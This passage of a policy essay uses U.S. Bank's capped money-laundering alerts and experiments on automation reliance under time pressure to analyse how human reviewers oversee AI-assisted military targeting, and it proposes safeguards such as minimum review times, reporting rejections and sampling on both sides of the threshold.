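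One part of the software gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts, regardless of the scores. The bank reviewed as many as 1,500 of these a month in 2004 and only 500 by 2009, although it had grown. Staff usually justified the cuts by saying that a second set of tools, which searched for specific warning signs, was more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank capped the busiest of those tools as well, which undercut an otherwise sensible reason to move investigators. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

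The bank knew what it was missing because it used below-threshold testing. Investigators took a sample of cases just under the cut-off and examined them as if they had been alerts. If many of these cases are suspicious, the cut-off is too high.

By October 2009, staff had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them led to a suspicious activity report:

17 / 47 ≈ 36%

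In a memo asking for more staff, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer gave the figure as 26%, apparently by mistake. Even with so few cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate was very probably above 20%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that the rates for four of the search tools had ranged from 30% to 80% over the previous year.

Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but did not have enough investigators, so in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The employee who wrote the minutes of the meeting knew that the regulator could ask to see them, and so recorded a different reason. A new compliance officer ordered an end to the cap on alerts, and in February 2013 the bank replaced it with score thresholds. It set them so that the system would still produce about 500 alerts a month, as it had under the cap.

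After regulators intervened, the bank reanalyzed six months of transactions without the old limits. It found 24,179 more alerts, which led to 2,121 reports:

2,121 / 24,179 ≈ 8.8%

This rate is much lower than in the samples, as expected if suspicious cases become rarer further below the cut-off. The comparison is rough because the bank had also broadened what it monitored. A report records only a suspicion, so none of these percentages measures proven crime.

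The bank spent more than $200 million on the corrections and increased its compliance staff by 156%. It also paid a $528 million penalty, according to the prosecutors' press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN (2018), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, likewise found that the bank had capped its alerts and put too few resources into the work.

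An organization has a reason to produce too few leads when it pays for the follow-up, and too many when others do that work. U.S. Bank had to pay to investigate its own alerts, while the NSA could leave the FBI to investigate its leads.

A result of 36% just below the line was a good reason for the bank to lower its threshold. The same result on a list of people to bomb would be a reason to stay well above it. Whether to act on a case depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes:

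act if chance of being correct > c / (c + b)

In this formula, c is the harm from acting on a wrong case and b is the benefit from acting on a correct one. If finding a money launderer is worth ten times the cost of a wasted investigation, the bank should examine any case with more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being money laundering. If the harm of killing the wrong person is four times the benefit of killing the right one, the chance of having the right person must exceed 80%. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree strongly about the second. But a commander who lowers the threshold because the target list is short does so even though neither c nor b has changed.

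### What hurried reviewers do

An experiment with pathology experts suggests that time pressure makes people rely on a machine more, without necessarily making them accept more of its mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

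| With the AI's estimate | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = copied) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI misled the experts equally often with and without the countdown, but their errors in those cases were larger with it. Each column has only 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference in error size could easily be chance. The increase in reliance is statistically significant. Across all the images, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it.

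Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) got similar results from 129 members of the public in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after two seconds' viewing and 14.8% after ten. Accuracy rose from 65% to 79% with the system's help, though people would have done better by always following it. When the system was wrong, it made them less accurate. This drop was larger under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

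In both studies, people formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's. B. began with the machine's answer and, by his account, had no need to look at the evidence behind it. The experiments may therefore understate the danger of a 20-second review. People in the experiments also looked only briefly at single items, whereas a targeting cell may have hundreds of names waiting.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models such a backlog mathematically. The average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time already taken up. This factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95% of the time. When reviewers are this busy, each extra minute spent on one case delays many others, so the efficient response is to check only the riskiest outputs and let more of the rest through. Reviewers therefore relax their scrutiny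 when the most work is arriving, even if none of them is lazy or biased.

In that model, missed errors come back to the same team as extra work, which gives reviewers some reason to be careful. Reviewers in a targeting cell would have even less practical reason to slow down, because a mistaken strike rarely comes back to the analyst who approved the name.

Training and attitude also matter. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public seven to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets had been better at the task in practice, but the gap remained after statistical adjustment for this. Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard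 to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already agreed with the advice.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people skeptical of AI caught more of its errors. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found overreliance on automated advice and four did not, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing realistic work. Good analysts may therefore resist bad advice better than most laboratory subjects, but that helps little if they are ordered to accept it. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures that require too much trust in an algorithm could cause errors even among well-calibrated staff.

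### The case for speed and the cost of safeguards

Armies have good reasons to want more targets faster. A rocket launcher may be gone within ten minutes of firing, and it can fire again if nobody destroys it. RUSI's paper on European militaries considers a war between British and Russian forces, in which commanders would have to delegate decisions and accept risk to keep up. One European general wants to be able to identify 3,000 targets a day. The paper recommends faster and more decentralized targeting, along with strong safeguards for civilians.

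In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a useful community against the army, and a list sorted by distance and weapon doesn't show those risks.

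Much of the demand for speed comes from moving targets, so safeguards should be heavier for buildings and for people whom nobody has to attack that day. A minimum review time is more affordable than it may sound. If 20 people spent five minutes on each decision, they could make 240 an hour, far fewer than the 18th Airborne Corps's goal of 1,000. But over the first month of the Iran war, even an hour for each of the 13,000 targets would have required only:

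13,000 / 30 ≈ 433 analyst hours a day

433 / 12 ≈ 36 analysts on 12-hour shifts

The rule would slow work mainly on the opening day, but analysts could do most of that day's reviews before the war. An analyst could also let the clock run without checking anything. Rosbach's experts had unlimited time for half the images and were misled on those as often as on the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and that they give a reason whether they agree or disagree. For a building, the rule could require a recent image and one source from outside the targeting database. This would take longer but be harder to fake.

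Reporting rejections takes almost no extra work. A commander who hears that reviewers approved 960 targets and rejected 40 learns more than one who hears only the 960. But few rejections can mean either good nominations or a careless review. An auditor can distinguish the two by adding nominations known to be wrong, provided that there is a reliable way to stop them before they reach a pilot. Rejections can also become a quota, and reviewers who have to reject 5% of nominations will do so whether or not that many are bad.

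Sampling on both sides of the threshold gives the most information for the effort. If analysts spent an hour on each of 100 names just above the threshold and 100 just below it, the work would take 200 hours and measure each error rate to within about ten percentage points. The upper sample would show how often the weakest accepted names were wrong, and the lower one how often names just below the threshold were wrongly excluded. Analysts would have to repeat the test whenever the threshold moved and, for a strike list, finish it before anyone on the list was attacked. They would also need better evidence than the system had used, or they would only confirm its mistakes.

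One remedy is to count only confirmed results, which works fairly well for leads that end in an interview. But it is slow, and the FBI did not measure the NSA's tips this way until more than four years after they began. Staff who get credit only for confirmed cases may also avoid difficult ones. The choice of result matters too, since an arrest is easy to confirm but may not show a superior whether the person was dangerous. In war, someone other than the people who carried out a strike should confirm who died in it, as the records of Phoenix and the battalion in Rafah show.

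A last safeguard, supported by Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, is to separate the people who set output goals from those who set evidence thresholds. They find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong rewards only for the first. A commander could then ask for more targets, but an office with its own chain of promotion would decide what evidence a target needs. This would slow a commander who has a good reason to take a risk, and it would require a way to settle disputes within minutes. The two offices would also have to talk to each other more than the NSA and the FBI did.

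The office that sets thresholds would also need protection from the people whose plans its tests upset. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer oversaw the monitoring program, did not answer requests for more investigators, and later removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The regulator had asked about the bank's alert practices for years without getting a straight answer. It found evidence of the caps in early 2014, soon after it assigned a new examiner who had once worked at the bank.
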